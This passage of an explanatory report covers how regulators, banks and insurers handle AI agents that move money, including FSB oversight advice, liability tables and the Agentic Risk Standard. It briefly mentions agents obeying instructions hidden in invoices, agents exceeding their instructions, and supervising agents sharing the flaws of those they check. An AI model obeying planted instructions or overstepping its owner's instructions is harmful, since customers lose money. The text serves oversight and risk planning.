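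The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after consulting on a June draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version calls more intensive human oversight "critical" for higher-risk uses and asks firms to define clearly when an agent must seek approval. The level of oversight should depend on the task's importance and risk, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is (InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026)). An agent that drafts emails may need only occasional checks, while one that can send $1 million may need approval for each transfer.

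The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change is useful because an agent that has handled 500 invoices sensibly may still obey an instruction hidden in invoice 501. PYMNTS reports that the FSB also says an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, so a firm can't rely on approval it gave a year earlier.

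TechCentral (2026) reports that the June draft had already proposed human approval for payments above certain thresholds. The draft also acknowledged that people can't continuously monitor large numbers of agents, and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes it as steering banks towards AI that supervises other AI. A supervising agent may be able to check more agents than people can, but unlike fixed limits, it can share the weaknesses of the agents it checks, as the manager in Project Vend did.

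The practices are voluntary. The FSB's July presentation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. They also focus on agents that financial firms use themselves. Foveal Risk Advisory, a small consultancy, told the FSB that the draft did not address what happens to a customer's payment rights when an agent acts. The agents that banks found in customers' accounts, which Barr described, fall into that gap because no bank had chosen or tested them.

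### Separate rules for agents' wallets

Denton, who is concerned more with customers' own agents, proposes a two-tier financial system in which people keep their present freedom over their money and agents get more restricted access. Possible rules include compulsory registration of wallets that agents control, limits on the value or purpose of those wallets, alerts for unusual activity, and a power prepared in advance to cut agents off in dangerous situations. Regulators could relax the rules if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

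A register of every agent's cap and available funds would fill a basic gap in the evidence. Regulators could add up these amounts, allow for shared accounts, and estimate how much money one flaw might move. They could then set combined limits.

But the agents that most need control are the least likely to be registered. A criminal won't declare an agent, and an agent that uses its owner's password looks like a person. Cryptocurrency wallets would be hard to register too, and Denton accepts that decentralised systems may need new solutions. His proposal, which is not Bank of England policy, also leaves open whether a central bank, a consumer regulator or a new authority would enforce the rules.

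### Who bears the loss?

Payment law in the UK, the EU and the US depends heavily on whether the customer authorised a payment. The table gives the usual position for consumers who pay from a bank account and have not been grossly negligent or dishonest.

| What happened | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief pays without permission | Bank refunds, customer may bear up to £35 | Bank refunds, customer may bear up to €50 | Bank refunds, customer may bear $50, or more after a late report |
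| A fraudster persuades the customer to send a transfer | Banks reimburse up to £85,000 for most domestic transfers | Usually the customer | Usually the customer |
| An agent with permission makes a mistake | Probably the customer | Probably the customer | Probably the customer, but disputed |
| A fraudster deceives an agent with permission | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The UK is unusual in the second row. Since October 2024, the bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it have had to split the cost of most such refunds equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. If a fake shop tricks a customer into sending £500, the customer's bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund, so the customer gets back at least £400. If the shop tricks the customer's agent instead, it is unclear whether the scheme applies, because it was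 written for cases where a person is deceived.

The EU has agreed on new payment rules that would require refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank, but they don't apply yet. Banks in the euro area must already check whether the recipient's name and account number match before a customer sends a transfer. That check would also catch some of the mistakes agents make.

In the US, lawyers and banks disagree about what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions. Lande (2026) argues in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. If a customer asked for one shirt and the agent bought ten, the customer may say they never authorised the other nine.

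Backbase's *AI in banking*, a post by a banking-software company, points to an exception in the rule. A customer who gives someone else their card and PIN usually can't claim a refund when that person spends too much, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Backbase applies the same exception to agents, which would leave the customer with the loss. But the exception refers to a "person", and courts may have to decide whether that covers software or the company behind it. The exception is even harder to apply to a hijacked agent, because the customer gave access to the agent and not to the thief.

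Card payments offer more protection. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready* reports that US consumers have 60 days from the statement date to dispute a charge and are liable for at most $50 of fraudulent charges. Card networks often allow longer under their own rules. A banker quoted in the article warns that customers may lose these rights if agents move their purchases to newer payment rails, and that those customers will then ask their banks for help whether or not the banks are legally responsible.

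A customer might also try to recover the money from the company that made the agent. Backbase notes that the terms of many AI tools probably require private arbitration instead of a court case. The EU's new product liability rules will cover software from December 2026, but they compensate people only for injury, damaged property and lost data. Money that an agent sent to the wrong account is a purely financial loss, so any compensation would have to come under other laws.

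A policy executive at Akoya, which connects apps to bank data, told a June 2026 conference that liability is one of the big unsolved questions holding back shopping agents (Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026)). The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents, according to Breeden. Who bears the losses will affect safety as well as fairness. Banks and AI companies have less reason to prevent mistakes if customers bear every loss, but banks have a strong reason to block agents altogether if they must cover every loss themselves, including those from agents they can't inspect.

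### Insuring an agent's mistakes

A contract can settle in advance who pays for a loss. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies proposed in April 2026. They start from the premise that better training makes failures rarer but can't guarantee that a particular customer won't lose money.

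The standard has three parts. For a task such as writing a report, the customer's fee is held in escrow until someone has verified the work. For a task that involves the customer's own funds, such as changing $10,000 into Canadian dollars, the agent's provider must first post collateral. An underwriter can also assess the risk, charge a premium and promise to repay the customer if the agent fails.

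Suppose the agent has a one in 2,000 chance of losing the whole $10,000. The average loss is $5, so an underwriter might charge $8. With 100,000 customers, it would collect $800,000 and expect to pay out about $500,000 for 50 failures. But if a shared flaw made 10% of the agents fail together, the claims would be $100 million, or 125 times the premiums. Without huge reserves, the underwriter would become insolvent, and customers would lose their protection when they needed it.

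Underwriting therefore suits mistakes that agents make separately better than mistakes that many agents make together. It could still reduce both if underwriters charged less for agents with low caps, delays on paying new payees and a variety of models. Underwriters need a record of past failures to set those prices, and the researchers acknowledge that accurate pricing will be the main difficulty.

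### Which limits are in force?

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | In force | Blocks many faulty orders if firms follow it, but Knight Capital didn't |
| US circuit breakers | In force | Worked as designed in March 2020, but not yet tested by a crash that AI agents caused |
| Refunds for unauthorised payments | In force in the UK, EU and US | Compensate victims, but their application to agents is uncertain |
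| AP2 and card networks' agent checks | Voluntary | Signatures reveal altered orders, but attackers can influence the agent earlier |
| FSB practices | Voluntary | No published measure of their effect on losses |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Proposed, with public code | No record yet of claims in a large failure |
| Registration and caps for agents' wallets | Proposed | None from a working scheme |
| Market-wide kill switch for AI | A question for regulators | None, though circuit breakers offer some lessons |

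The measures already in force were mostly written for people and simpler programs. Some also work well for AI agents, since a cap enforced by a bank doesn't depend on who or what wrote the order. The best direct evidence for limits on language-model agents comes from small experiments such as *LivePI*, which tested its defences on one agent at a time. Nobody has published a comparable test of a combined spending limit or a kill switch with thousands of agents paying through several banks. In that setting, a limit that protects one bank might lead agents to move their money to another.
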